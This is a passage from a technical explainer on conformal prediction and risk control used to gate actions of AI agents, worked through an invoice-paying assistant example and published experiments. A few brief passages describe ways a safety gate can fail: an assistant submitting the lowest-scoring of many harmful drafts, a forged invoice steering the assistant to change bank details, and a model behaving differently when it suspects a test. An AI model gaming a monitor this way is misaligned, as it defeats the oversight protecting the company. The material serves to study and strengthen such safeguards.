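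Angelopoulos combines the same accounting with the stability method. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted images, the estimated β was 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% without a correction for β and just over 90% with it. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative and its results varied more between samples, partly because it provides a stronger guarantee.

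The correction matters more when a gate rarely acts. Since β applies to the average over all proposals, the limit on selective risk is α + β/p, where p is the share of proposals the gate acts on. If the gate acts on 20% of proposals, a β of 0.006 adds 3 percentage points. The paper's corollary adds β without dividing it by p, which understates the possible error unless the gate acts on every proposal.

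More recent work covers the whole system, not just one classifier. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) certifies the error rate among mathematical answers that a system accepts with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The user can choose a threshold on the calibration data and correct for the number of thresholds considered, or choose one on separate development data and then certify it without a correction. The certificate holds only while the whole pipeline, from generating an answer to searching for a proof, stays unchanged, so replacing the language model would require a new certificate.

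A certificate for selective risk alone doesn't show how much work the gate will save. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds selective risk, the share acted on and the usefulness of the result, even when the user uses the data to choose two thresholds. This goes further than Li's proposal to set a minimum share, because a single confidence level covers all three bounds.

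### Choosing which actions in a batch to run

If the company processes its invoices once a week, it can look at the whole batch before choosing which payments to run. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) developed a method for this in *Conformal Alignment*. They use "alignment" to mean that an output meets a criterion the user has chosen, such as agreement with an expert's report. Their method limits the expected fraction of failures among the selected outputs, where the fraction is zero if nothing is selected.

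For payments, the method works in three steps:

1. For each new payment, count the harmful calibration cases with the same score or lower, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is a p-value, which is small if few harmful cases looked as safe as this payment.
2. Sort the p-values of the m new payments from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and run the k payments with the smallest p-values.

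Suppose the company has 199 calibration cases and 100 new payments, and accepts a 10% failure rate. If 11 harmful calibration cases score at or below the 60th-lowest-scoring payment, that payment's p-value is 12/200, or 0.06. About six out of 100 harmful payments would therefore score this low. Running the 60 lowest-scoring payments gives an estimated failure rate of 6/60, or 10%, which just meets the target.

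This guarantee is also an average, taken over batches as well as calibration sets. A method that selected no payments in nine weeks out of ten, and only harmful ones in the tenth, would have an expected failure rate of 10%. When a batch contains a single payment, the rule is identical to conformal risk control, and the guarantee covers only harm per proposal. The method therefore gives no guarantee on selective risk for an assistant that has to decide on each invoice as it arrives.

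Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The average failure rate over 500 runs stayed within the target for both models. At a 5% target, the method selected about half of LLaMA's correct answers but almost none of the correct answers from OPT, which was wrong about half the time. They compared this with asking the model for the probability that its answer was right and accepting the answer if that probability was above 1 − α. This alternative exceeded the target failure rate and found fewer of the correct answers.

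In a second test, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. The failure rate again stayed within the target, and 500 labelled scans were enough for useful results, with 350 used to train a predictor of report quality and 150 used for calibration. A report passed if at least 12 of 14 findings, as extracted by software, matched the radiologist's report, so a passing report could still be wrong about two findings. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that the software's assessment can differ from a human's. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) replaces the pass-or-fail criterion with a loss that can vary in size, so a missed tumour could count for more than a minor error.

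### Choosing among several actions

A gate decides whether to run one proposed action, but a system may have several to choose from. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, studied how to choose among them when the only information available is a prediction set. The user assigns a utility to every combination of action and true answer, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each action, the system finds the lowest utility over the answers in the set. It then takes the action whose lowest utility is highest.

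Kiyani and colleagues used these utilities in an experiment on chest X-rays:

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

If the prediction set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst outcome is 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for testing, so the system orders a test. If the set contains only pneumonia, it prescribes antibiotics.

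The single-answer gate is a special case of this rule. Suppose the assistant can pay Meridian Print, pay Meridian Paper or ask, and asking is better than a wrong payment but worse than a right one. Under the rule, the assistant pays when the set contains one supplier and asks when it contains both. It can also act on larger sets if one action suits every answer in them. For example, if the company books equipment and software to the same account, the assistant can book an expense that could be either without asking the bookkeeper.

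The guarantee follows from coverage. Whenever the set contains the true answer, the utility of the chosen action is at least the worst-case utility the system calculated. With 95% coverage, the utility therefore reaches that level in at least 95% of cases on average. In the example with pneumonia and COVID-19, the system can attach a worst-case utility of 7 to its decision to test.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal when the system knows only the prediction set and its coverage, which is above 50%. No other rule based on the set achieves a higher average guaranteed utility under the worst data distribution consistent with that coverage. They also prove that using prediction sets need not reduce the best achievable average guaranteed utility, since even a decision-maker who knew the true probabilities could reach it by applying the rule to well-designed sets.

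These results apply to a decision-maker who wants a high minimum outcome in most cases. One who wants the highest average utility should use calibrated probabilities and pick the action with the highest expected utility. The minimum also does not reflect how bad the outcome is in the remaining cases. If the allowed failure rate is 5%, an action that goes wrong 4% of the time can look equally good whether the failure is a late fee or the loss of the company's savings.

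Kiyani and colleagues developed an algorithm called Risk-Averse Calibration to design the sets. It gives more coverage to the cases where extra coverage raises the guaranteed utility most. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but the sets are close to optimal only if the probabilities are close to the truth.

They compared Risk-Averse Calibration with three standard ways of building prediction sets and with a policy that maximised expected utility using the model's calibrated probabilities. Risk-Averse Calibration had the highest average utility of the methods that used prediction sets. The expected-utility policy had a higher average still, but it chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. With a 2% risk budget, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced that figure to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second experiment,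 on film recommendations, a 5% budget made the system 75% less likely to recommend films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and lowered average utility by 15%.

The 2% budget in the X-ray experiment covers all patients together, so the error rate could be higher among patients with COVID-19 or among those who receive a particular action. For example, if the system sends only a small share of patients home without treatment, its calculated worst case could be wrong for many of them while the overall error rate stays at 2%. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each action and each condition to future work.

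## What the guarantees leave out: single cases, rare harms and long tasks

Average coverage can meet its target even when the system is nearly always wrong on one group of cases. Suppose nine-tenths of a company's expenses are easy, and the prediction set contains the right heading for 99% of those but only 9% of the rest. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%, which exactly meets a 90% target. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of all patients but could fail for every patient under 25. Both failures are possible even when the cases are exchangeable, however large the calibration set is.

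The 95% is the rate at which prediction sets contain the correct answer across all patients, not the probability that one patient's set does. It is easy to misread because each set uses information about the patient and so changes from case to case. Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, criticises a medical commentary that recommended the method for its "personalized measures of uncertainty".

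The threshold also makes the set for one case depend on unrelated cases. If foreign invoices are harder to match than domestic ones, a calibration set with more foreign invoices gives a higher threshold, which enlarges the sets for domestic invoices. Datta, Polson and colleagues cite this dependence on the mix of inputs as one reason why conformal prediction is not a disguised form of Bayesian reasoning.

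### Why no method can cover every single case

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for each input, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can achieve this with useful prediction sets.

The proof works because a finite calibration set cannot rule out a different correct label for a small enough group of similar cases. Suppose that in the real world a train ticket receipt, and others like it, belong under travel. A second world is identical, except that receipts almost indistinguishable from this one belong under training. If "almost indistinguishable" is narrow enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain no such receipt. The calibration data then look the same in both worlds, so the method is almost equally likely to include "training" in this receipt's prediction set in each. It must include "training"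 at least 90% of the time in the second world, where that is the right answer, and therefore at least 90% of the time in the real world too.

The argument works for any heading, so with four headings the average set must contain at least 3.6 of them. The model with random scores produced sets of that average size. For a numerical prediction, Vovk shows that the prediction set has infinite length with at least 90% probability.

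The company can avoid this problem in two ways. If exactly the same input keeps coming back, such as an identical rent invoice every month, it can calibrate on those invoices alone. It can also assume that similar receipts nearly always belong under similar headings, which rules out the second world. With enough data, this kind of assumption allows coverage close to 90% for each input, but only if the assumption is true.

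Barber and colleagues asked whether it would be easier to reach a weaker goal, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. A crude method is to calibrate for 99.5% coverage overall. The sets then miss the right answer in at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss falls in one such group, the miss rate there is at most 5%. This method needs at least 199 calibration cases and usually gives much larger sets. The paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of cases that nobody would think to name.

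Restricting the groups to sets of similar cases does not always help. If each case consists of at least 2n + 1 numbers, where n is the number of cases, a closely related theorem again rules out doing much better than the crude approach. For 500 invoices, the threshold is 1,001 numbers each, and language models often use more to represent a text.

### Coverage for chosen groups

Guarantees for separate groups are easier to achieve if the company names a few groups in advance. The simplest method gives each group its own threshold. Suppose 400 of the 500 old invoices are domestic and 100 are foreign. Each group then gets the usual guarantee, and good results on domestic invoices can no longer make up for bad ones on foreign invoices. But the foreign threshold depends on only 100 cases, so its realised coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a threshold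 based on all 500. Dividing the invoices by twelve countries and five size bands would create 60 groups. With a 10% risk budget, each group needs at least nine cases to get a useful threshold, so the company would need at least 540 invoices.

The groups can also be defined by the correct answer. A company that screens invoices for fraud can calibrate one threshold on past frauds and another on genuine invoices, which limits missed frauds and false alarms separately. The two limits can differ. Vovk gives the example of email, where losing a genuine message usually does much more harm than letting a junk message through.

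A separate threshold for each group does not work when groups overlap, since an invoice can be foreign, large and from a new supplier at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead make the threshold a sum of adjustments, one for each group the invoice belongs to, and fit the adjustments by quantile regression. For 90% coverage, the regression penalizes a score above its threshold nine times as much per unit of distance as a score below it. When the total penalty is as low as possible, about one score in ten is above the threshold in every group, because otherwise changing that group's adjustment would lower the penalty. The fit also includes the new case, with each possible score tried in turn. The new case is therefore treated the same way as the old ones, so the guarantee again follows from exchangeability.

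Every group then has at least 90% coverage, but some may have more, which makes their sets larger and leads to more deferrals. If scores have no ties, the excess is at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of cases, where n is the number of calibration cases. With ten groups and 999 calibration cases, the limit is 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half of all cases. For a group that makes up 5%, it is 20 points, which would allow even sets that contain every answer. Reducing that limit to 2 points requires 9,999 calibration cases. A randomised version of the method removes the excess. If the number of adjustments reaches n + 1, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the basic method keeps every possible answer.

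Grouping is one way to give some inputs more weight than others, but the method also works for smoother weightings, such as one that rises with invoice size. It can therefore maintain coverage when the mix of inputs changes in a way the company has allowed for. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers weightings that depend on the right answer as well as the input. If the company can't tell which group an invoice belongs to, a second model can estimate it, as Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) propose in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. Their guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

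All of these methods protect only the groups or weightings that someone chose beforehand. The company will probably think of foreign invoices, but it may not think of handwritten invoices from suppliers that recently changed their names. Poor coverage in such a group is also hard to discover later. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, call evaluating conditional coverage one of the most persistent challenges in assessing predictive systems.

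### Rare and unequal harms

Very small risk budgets require a lot of data even without groups. Conformal risk control adds 1 to the total loss over the n calibration cases and divides by n + 1. Even if the gate would have caused no harm in any of those cases, the result is 1/(n + 1), so the gate has to defer every case if the budget is smaller than that. Split conformal prediction has the same minimum.

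A 5% budget therefore needs at least 19 labelled cases, a 0.1% budget needs 999, and a budget of one in a million needs 999,999. At 1,000 invoices a month, the company would take 83 years to collect that many. Even then, the threshold would have to be below the score of every harmful proposal in the calibration set, so one harmful proposal with a very low score could stop nearly all automation. A looser gate might have a true harm rate far below one in a million, but the method could not certify that with fewer cases.

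High confidence requires even more cases. Suppose the company has already fixed its threshold and wants to be 95% confident that the gate causes harm in less than 0.1% of cases. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no harm in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so the company needs that many cases without harm. If one case is harmful, it needs about 4,740 in total. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it needs about three million cases without harm.

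These figures are for harm per proposal. A gate that acts on a fifth of proposals would need about 15,000 labelled proposals to establish a selective risk (harm per action taken) of 0.1%. Labelling mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. A bookkeeper who mislabels one invoice in 1,000 would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million labels, far too many to measure a harm rate of one in a million.

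The largest harms are often among the rarest, and a limit on average loss can hide them. An average loss of €20 per proposal could mean that one proposal in 50 loses €1,000, or that one in 50,000 loses €1 million. A small company could plan for losses of the first kind, but a single loss of the second kind might bankrupt it.

A larger maximum loss also raises the minimum number of calibration cases, because conformal risk control assumes that the new case will have that loss. With a maximum of €1,000 and a budget of €20, the company needs at least 49 cases. With a maximum of €1 million, it needs at least 49,999, and that is enough only if the gate loses no money on any of them. A separate budget for large losses would prevent many small savings from offsetting one disaster, but a strict one would also require many calibration cases. Sending every large payment to the bookkeeper is simpler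 and requires no estimate of how often such payments go wrong.

### Long tasks

If an agent takes 100 actions to finish a task, and each action independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Without independence, the same 1% rate of harm per action is compatible with very different rates per task. Only 1% of tasks cause harm if the harmful actions all occur in the same tasks, but every task does if each contains exactly one harmful action.

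By the union bound, the probability of at least one harm is at most the sum of the probabilities for each action, however the actions depend on one another. To keep harm within 5% of tasks, the company can therefore allow each of the 100 actions a risk of 0.05%. If the actions were independent, it could allow only slightly more, 0.0513%. If harmful actions tend to cluster in a few tasks, though, the union bound can be far stricter than necessary. A limit of 0.05% also requires at least 1,999 labelled cases.

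The company can avoid this by calibrating on whole episodes, each a complete run of an agent on a task. An episode's loss is 1 if the agent causes harm at any point. For a 5% budget, the company then needs at least 19 episodes. If it wants 95% confidence that a fixed gate keeps the rate below 5%, it needs 59 independent episodes without harm.

At 100 actions each, 59 episodes contain 5,900 actions. Reaching the same conclusion through the union bound takes 5,990 harmless actions that are independent of each other, and actions in the same task usually aren't. If the agent misreads an invoice at the start, it may repeat the mistake in every later step. To get independent actions, the company might have to take one from each of 5,990 tasks.

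Setting the threshold is harder for episodes than for single payments, because the gate changes what happens next. If the gate defers the third action and the bookkeeper corrects the supplier, the other 97 actions may differ from those in the old records. The company therefore has to run episodes with the gate in place. A stricter gate could also do more harm, for example by stopping the agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, so that someone pays the invoice again. The guarantee of conformal risk control could then fail. The company could instead use *Learn then Test* on a few thresholds, with a fresh set of complete episodes for each.

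Counting by episode also lets the company ignore mistakes that the agent repairs. If the agent pays the wrong supplier and recovers the money two steps later, the task as a whole may have been harmless despite that harmful action.

### Outcomes missing from the calibration set

Suppose all the harmful proposals in the company's calibration set were duplicate payments or payments to the wrong supplier. Then someone sends a forged invoice to get the assistant to change a supplier's bank details. If one invoice in 1,000 is a forgery of this kind, 500 randomly chosen past invoices have a 61% chance of containing none. The cases are still exchangeable and the average guarantee still holds, but the gate could let every forgery through because forgeries are rare enough to stay within the allowed error rate.

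If cases are exchangeable, past cases can be used to estimate how often a new kind will turn up. Among the old cases and one new case together, the new one is as likely as any other to be the only one of its kind. The chance that it is of a new kind is therefore roughly the share of past cases that were the only ones of their kind. If 10 of the 500 old invoices were each unlike all the others, the next invoice has about a 2% chance of being a kind the company has not seen. This calculation, called the Good–Turing estimate, depends on how finely the bookkeeper sorts invoices into kinds, and it does not show which new kinds will be harmful.

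The guarantee can fail if the calibration set systematically leaves out some outcomes. If the company calibrates only on invoices from suppliers on file, the prediction set for an invoice from a new supplier cannot contain the right answer, whatever the threshold. In *CP-POL + PPI*, Ngnie proposes adding a calibrated test for novelty, but also proves that no test based on the inputs alone can work without further assumptions. Such a test can work only if new kinds of case look different from familiar ones, and a forged invoice can be an exact copy of a genuine one.

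If a model is confident about a novel case, its preferred answer still gets a low nonconformity score. The score is therefore not a test for novelty, although Hullman notes that some medical papers describe it as a measure of how strange a new patient is.

### Is the guarantee worth having?

*When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (Hullman, 2024) summarises an argument by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht that conformal guarantees are often of little use. He argues that the guarantees hold on average, while people usually want to know about the case in front of them. He also thinks researchers care too much about having a guarantee and too little about whether the resulting sets are useful. With only two calibration cases, for example, the method can still guarantee 95% coverage, but only by keeping every answer.

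Recht's broadest objection is that if later steps can correct a bad decision, it hardly matters whether the prediction set was right: "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong." By this reasoning, a company that can reverse any payment within a day might gain more from a good procedure for doing so than from a better threshold.

That argument is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo. In a comment on Hullman's post, Andrew Gelman accepts that explicit uncertainty may matter less in a series of small decisions that can be adjusted along the way, but argues that it matters much more in a single large decision with little room to adapt. A transfer to a fraudster is closer to a single large decision, so a gate is most useful there.

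Hullman agrees with Recht about the limits but thinks the value of a prediction set depends on the decision and on what people would do without it. For systems that act without a person, Hullman finds it hard to argue that conformal prediction adds nothing compared with ignoring uncertainty. But ignoring uncertainty is a weak baseline, since the company could also pick a threshold by checking past errors, without any theorem.

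*What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, a response to Recht on John Cherian's website, compares conformal prediction with this simpler approach. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% budget, the conformal correction raises average coverage by only 1 percentage point, which is small compared with the variation between calibration sets. The correction matters more when the budget is strict and the sample is small. With 100 cases and a 1% budget, it cuts the average rate of missing the right answer from 2% to 1%. The post attributes most of the method's value to the choice of score and the use of cases kept out of training, neither of which requires the correction.

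Other researchers have tried to make the guarantee more relevant. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* shows that split conformal methods come close to their target coverage with high probability for the calibration set the user has. This reduces the worry about an unlucky calibration set but not about single cases. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) calibrates decisions directly, because fields such as control theory and logistics judge an algorithm by its decisions, and prediction sets make little sense in many of their problems.

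Cherian's post also questions whether coverage for a single input is always the right goal. If the input is every pixel of a photograph, what the photograph shows may no longer be random. Similarly, Meridian Print either sent a particular invoice or did not. A 90% figure for that invoice has to come from a group of similar invoices, and someone has to decide which ones count as similar.

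## When use differs from calibration, including through the system's own actions

Coverage can fall even if the software doesn't change. In the earlier example, the prediction sets included the right supplier for 95% of domestic invoices and 70% of foreign ones. One invoice in five was foreign, so overall coverage was 90%. If half of next year's invoices are foreign, coverage at the same rates will be 82.5%. The old invoices are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, so the coverage theorem doesn't apply.

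### How exchangeability fails

The change in the share of foreign invoices is a covariate shift, meaning that some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the right answer for a given input stays the same. Other changes alter the right answers. If laptops no longer count as equipment under new tax rules, a laptop receipt that looks the same as last year's now belongs under a different heading, and last year's label is wrong.

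An update to the model can also break exchangeability, because the old threshold came from the old model's scores. If the model matches invoices to suppliers, the company can easily recalibrate by scoring its 500 old invoices again with the new model, provided that the new model did not train on them. An agent that proposes actions is harder to recalibrate, because the bookkeeper labelled the payments that the old version proposed, and the new version may propose different ones that nobody has labelled.

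The third cause is a new policy, meaning a new rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, if the company tells its assistant to pay early whenever a supplier offers a discount, the assistant may propose many payments on provisional invoices, which were rare in the calibration set.

Even a change in how the assistant picks its proposals counts as a new policy. Suppose 5% of harmful proposals score low enough to pass the gate. If the assistant now drafts ten independent harmful proposals for an invoice and submits the one with the lowest score, the chance that it passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

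Calibration done in a test environment may also fail to hold in use if the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest a test. This is an inference, not an established result.

### Reweighting the old cases

If the company knows how the mix of inputs has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction. The weight w(x) of an input x is its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the share

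pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the shares of all cases scoring at or below it add up to at least 1 − α. The new case has a share too, but since nobody knows its right answer yet, the method treats its score as infinite. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

Suppose 400 of the 500 old invoices are domestic and 100 are foreign, and the company expects an even split from now on. A domestic invoice has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a foreign one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each foreign invoice counts four times as much as a domestic one. The total weight of each group is 250, which matches the even split.

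The proof adapts the rank argument. The 500 old invoices and the new one are pooled with no record of which is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, an invoice's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so the new score falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

The method fails if new inputs include a kind that could not have occurred in calibration, because no weight can make up for missing cases. Inputs that were possible but very rare in calibration get very large weights. With a 10% risk budget, a new input that weighs more than a ninth of the calibration total has more than 10% of the combined weight, so the method has to keep every possible answer, and a gate that acts only when one answer remains defers.

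Unequal weights also make the threshold less precise. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the 500 invoices it gives 320.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data to favour certain conditions, and repeated the test on 5,000 random splits. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split than it had without the shift. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

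A company would usually have to estimate the weights, which it can do without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are the same size, the weight is the probability that the input is new divided by the probability that it is old. In the example, a perfect classifier would give a foreign invoice a 71% chance of being new, so the weight is 0.714/0.286, which is again 2.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe weights for label shift, in which the mix of right answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer do not.

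As with ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees that hold with high confidence for the one set the user has. Bounds based on the largest weight can be far too pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, one group of inputs has a weight of about 21 and the rest have weights of about 0.99. A bound that scales with the largest weight is as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, though almost every case counts nearly as much as before.

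### When nobody knows how the data changed

Often the company will suspect that old invoices are less relevant than recent ones, but will have no ratio to calculate. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights that the user fixes in advance, without looking at the data. They prove that, for weights between 0 and 1,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

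Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after calibration case i swaps places with the new case. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case.

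Suppose the company's 500 invoices are independent, and each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the distance from the new invoice. With equal weights, the bound limits the loss of coverage to 5 percentage points. If each invoice instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the limit drops to 1.9 points. But the effective sample size also drops, from 500 to about 196, which makes the threshold less precise.

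The bound also holds if the distances compare only the nonconformity scores, which can make it much tighter. If suppliers redesign their invoices in ways that don't affect the model's output, the inputs change a lot but the scores do not, so coverage is unaffected.

In a test on Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Fixed weights also preserve the guarantee when there is no shift, because every distance is then zero. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) combines fixed weights with risk control, so a company could use them when it calibrates on harm.

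In practice, however, the company doesn't know the distances, so it cannot use the bound to certify its coverage. If a new kind of fraud makes next month's invoices very different, the possible loss of coverage may exceed 90 points, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The company can still look for evidence of a shift. If the cases are exchangeable, the right answer in a new case should score above nine-tenths of the calibration scores about one time in ten. If it does so three times in ten over several hundred cases, the company should recalibrate.

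### A test with robot movements

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tests what happens when the distribution of actions changes but the model does not. Its world model predicts features of the next camera image from recent images and a planned movement of a Franka robot arm. The nonconformity score is the prediction error.

The data came from 15 recorded episodes in which a physical robot arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. These contained 192 usable transitions, each consisting of a movement and the image that followed it. Mittal and Gupta constructed the shift by resampling these transitions so that small movements were more common in calibration and large ones in testing. They did not run a new policy on the robot. The shift was demanding because the model's errors tended to grow with the size of the movement (the correlation was 0.80).

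Each run used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows averages over 50 runs. The weights came from a classifier that estimated whether a movement belonged to the calibration or the test distribution.

| Total variation distance | Coverage without weights | Coverage with estimated weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
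| 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

Under the strongest shift, the weights ranged from about 0.05 to 20. Engineers sometimes cap large weights to make a threshold more stable. When Mittal and Gupta capped them at 5, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights corresponded to a milder shift than the real one. They prove that errors in the weights cannot reduce coverage by more than the total variation distance between the real new distribution and the one the weights imply. With uncapped weights, that distance was below 1% throughout.

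Estimating the weights was easier here than usual because the shift depended only on the size of the movement, the classifier used that feature, and its formula had the right form. With a real change of policy, engineers might not know which features matter. The 500 calibration draws also came from only 192 distinct transitions, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would work on new episodes.

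The result covers single predictions, but a policy also affects which situations come up later. On the first step, the weight only has to correct for the new action probabilities, but after that it also has to correct for how often the robot reaches each situation. Weighting whole episodes is harder still, because the actions' probability ratios multiply. If a new policy makes each of 100 recorded actions 1.1 times as likely, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800.

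### When the calibration data affect the next action

In the robot test, the new distribution did not depend on the calibration data, but it often does when a system learns from its results. A laboratory might measure some proteins, train a model on the measurements and use the model to choose which proteins to make next. Different measurements would have led to different choices. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, call this feedback covariate shift.

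Ordinary weights require the new input to be independent of the old data, which is not the case when a model trained on that data picks the input. Fannjiang and colleagues instead use weights that account for how likely the model would have been to pick each input if it had been trained on the other cases. This gives valid prediction sets for any regression model, but only if one can calculate those probabilities.

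A safety margin can create a similar loop. Cherenson and Panagou studied simulated teams of robots whose controllers use a calibrated margin to allow for errors. Changing the margin changes how the robots move, which changes the errors the margin is meant to cover. Their method therefore alternates between running missions and updating the margin. Each new margin must exceed the calibrated threshold by at least the largest increase in errors that the update could cause.

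Cherenson and Panagou ran their method for five rounds of 500 simulated missions in which three light-lift and three heavy-lift drones carried a load together. With a 90% target, the final margins covered the errors of all the light-lift drones in 99.93% of missions and of all the heavy-lift drones in 96.11%. They could calculate how strongly the errors depend on the margins because they had equations for the drones and limits on the disturbances, but nobody has comparable equations for a language-model agent.

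### Limiting how far a new policy can move

Suppose a company has an old policy that it trusts and a new one that does more without asking. It could use weighted data from the old policy to estimate the risk of many versions of the new one, and then, among the versions with low enough estimated risk, choose the one that does the most without asking. This favours versions whose risk was underestimated by chance.

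Prinster and colleagues make the choice part of the calibration. The company can know exactly how the probabilities of the actions have changed, even though it does not know how the world will respond to the new policy. Conformal policy control limits the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the safe policy's. For a cap β, it multiplies each of the safe policy's probabilities by β, takes the lower of that number and the new policy's probability, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

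Suppose that for a certain type of invoice the safe policy pays 10% of the time and asks 90% of the time, while the new policy pays 80% and asks 20%. With β = 1, the lower of the two probabilities is 0.1 for paying and 0.2 for asking. After rescaling, the capped policy pays a third of the time. It matches the safe policy at β = 0.2 and the new policy at β = 8.

To choose β, the method starts with the strictest cap and raises it step by step. At each step it reweights the recorded harms to match the capped policy. With β = 1, the capped policy pays 3.3 times as often as the safe one, so each harmful payment in the old records counts 3.3 times as much. The method adds an allowance for the worst possible outcome of the next action, and stops before the total exceeds the risk budget. If 3% of these payments are harmful and asking never causes harm, the rate of harm per proposal is 0.3% under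 the safe policy, 2.4% under the new one and 1% with β = 1. With a 1% budget and plenty of data, the method would settle on a cap close to 1.

The system then applies the cap by rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio, drawing again after each rejection. With β = 1, it accepts every "ask" but only one in eight "pay" actions, and it needs 3.3 draws per invoice on average. The company can change its risk budget without retraining either policy.

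The expected loss is guaranteed to stay within α plus an instability term, which depends on how much the cap would change if one calibration case were replaced. If losses are between 0 and 1, the budget α is 5%, and the relative change in the cap averages 2%, the limit is 5% + 0.95 × 2%, or 6.9%.

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. The first tested their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can both rise and fall, and did not involve a change of policy. A filter removed low-confidence claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. Over 25 random splits and budgets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims among those kept stayed within the budget. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, including *Learn then Test*. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers,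 so the measured error rates depend on the accuracy of its labels.

In the second experiment, a model chose which data to learn from next. It started with 48 records from one of three data sets, on robot arms, wing noise and medical care, and picked ten more, one at a time. The researchers had marked some records, mainly unusual ones, as off limits. A model that selects for new information tends to pick those same records. With the limit on forbidden picks set at 20%, the method kept the rate at that level while the model's predictions improved, in some cases more than they did without the limit.

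The third experiment used a small language model to write strings of 32 symbols, in a simplified version of protein design. Some strings were infeasible, like proteins that a cell cannot produce. Without control, the share of infeasible strings rose above 80% over 20 rounds of training towards higher-scoring strings. The method held that share to the chosen limit, and a moderate limit, which here meant above 60%, gave slightly better final results because the model wasted fewer attempts. A company could not accept that failure rate in its payments, though it may be acceptable for designs in a simulation.

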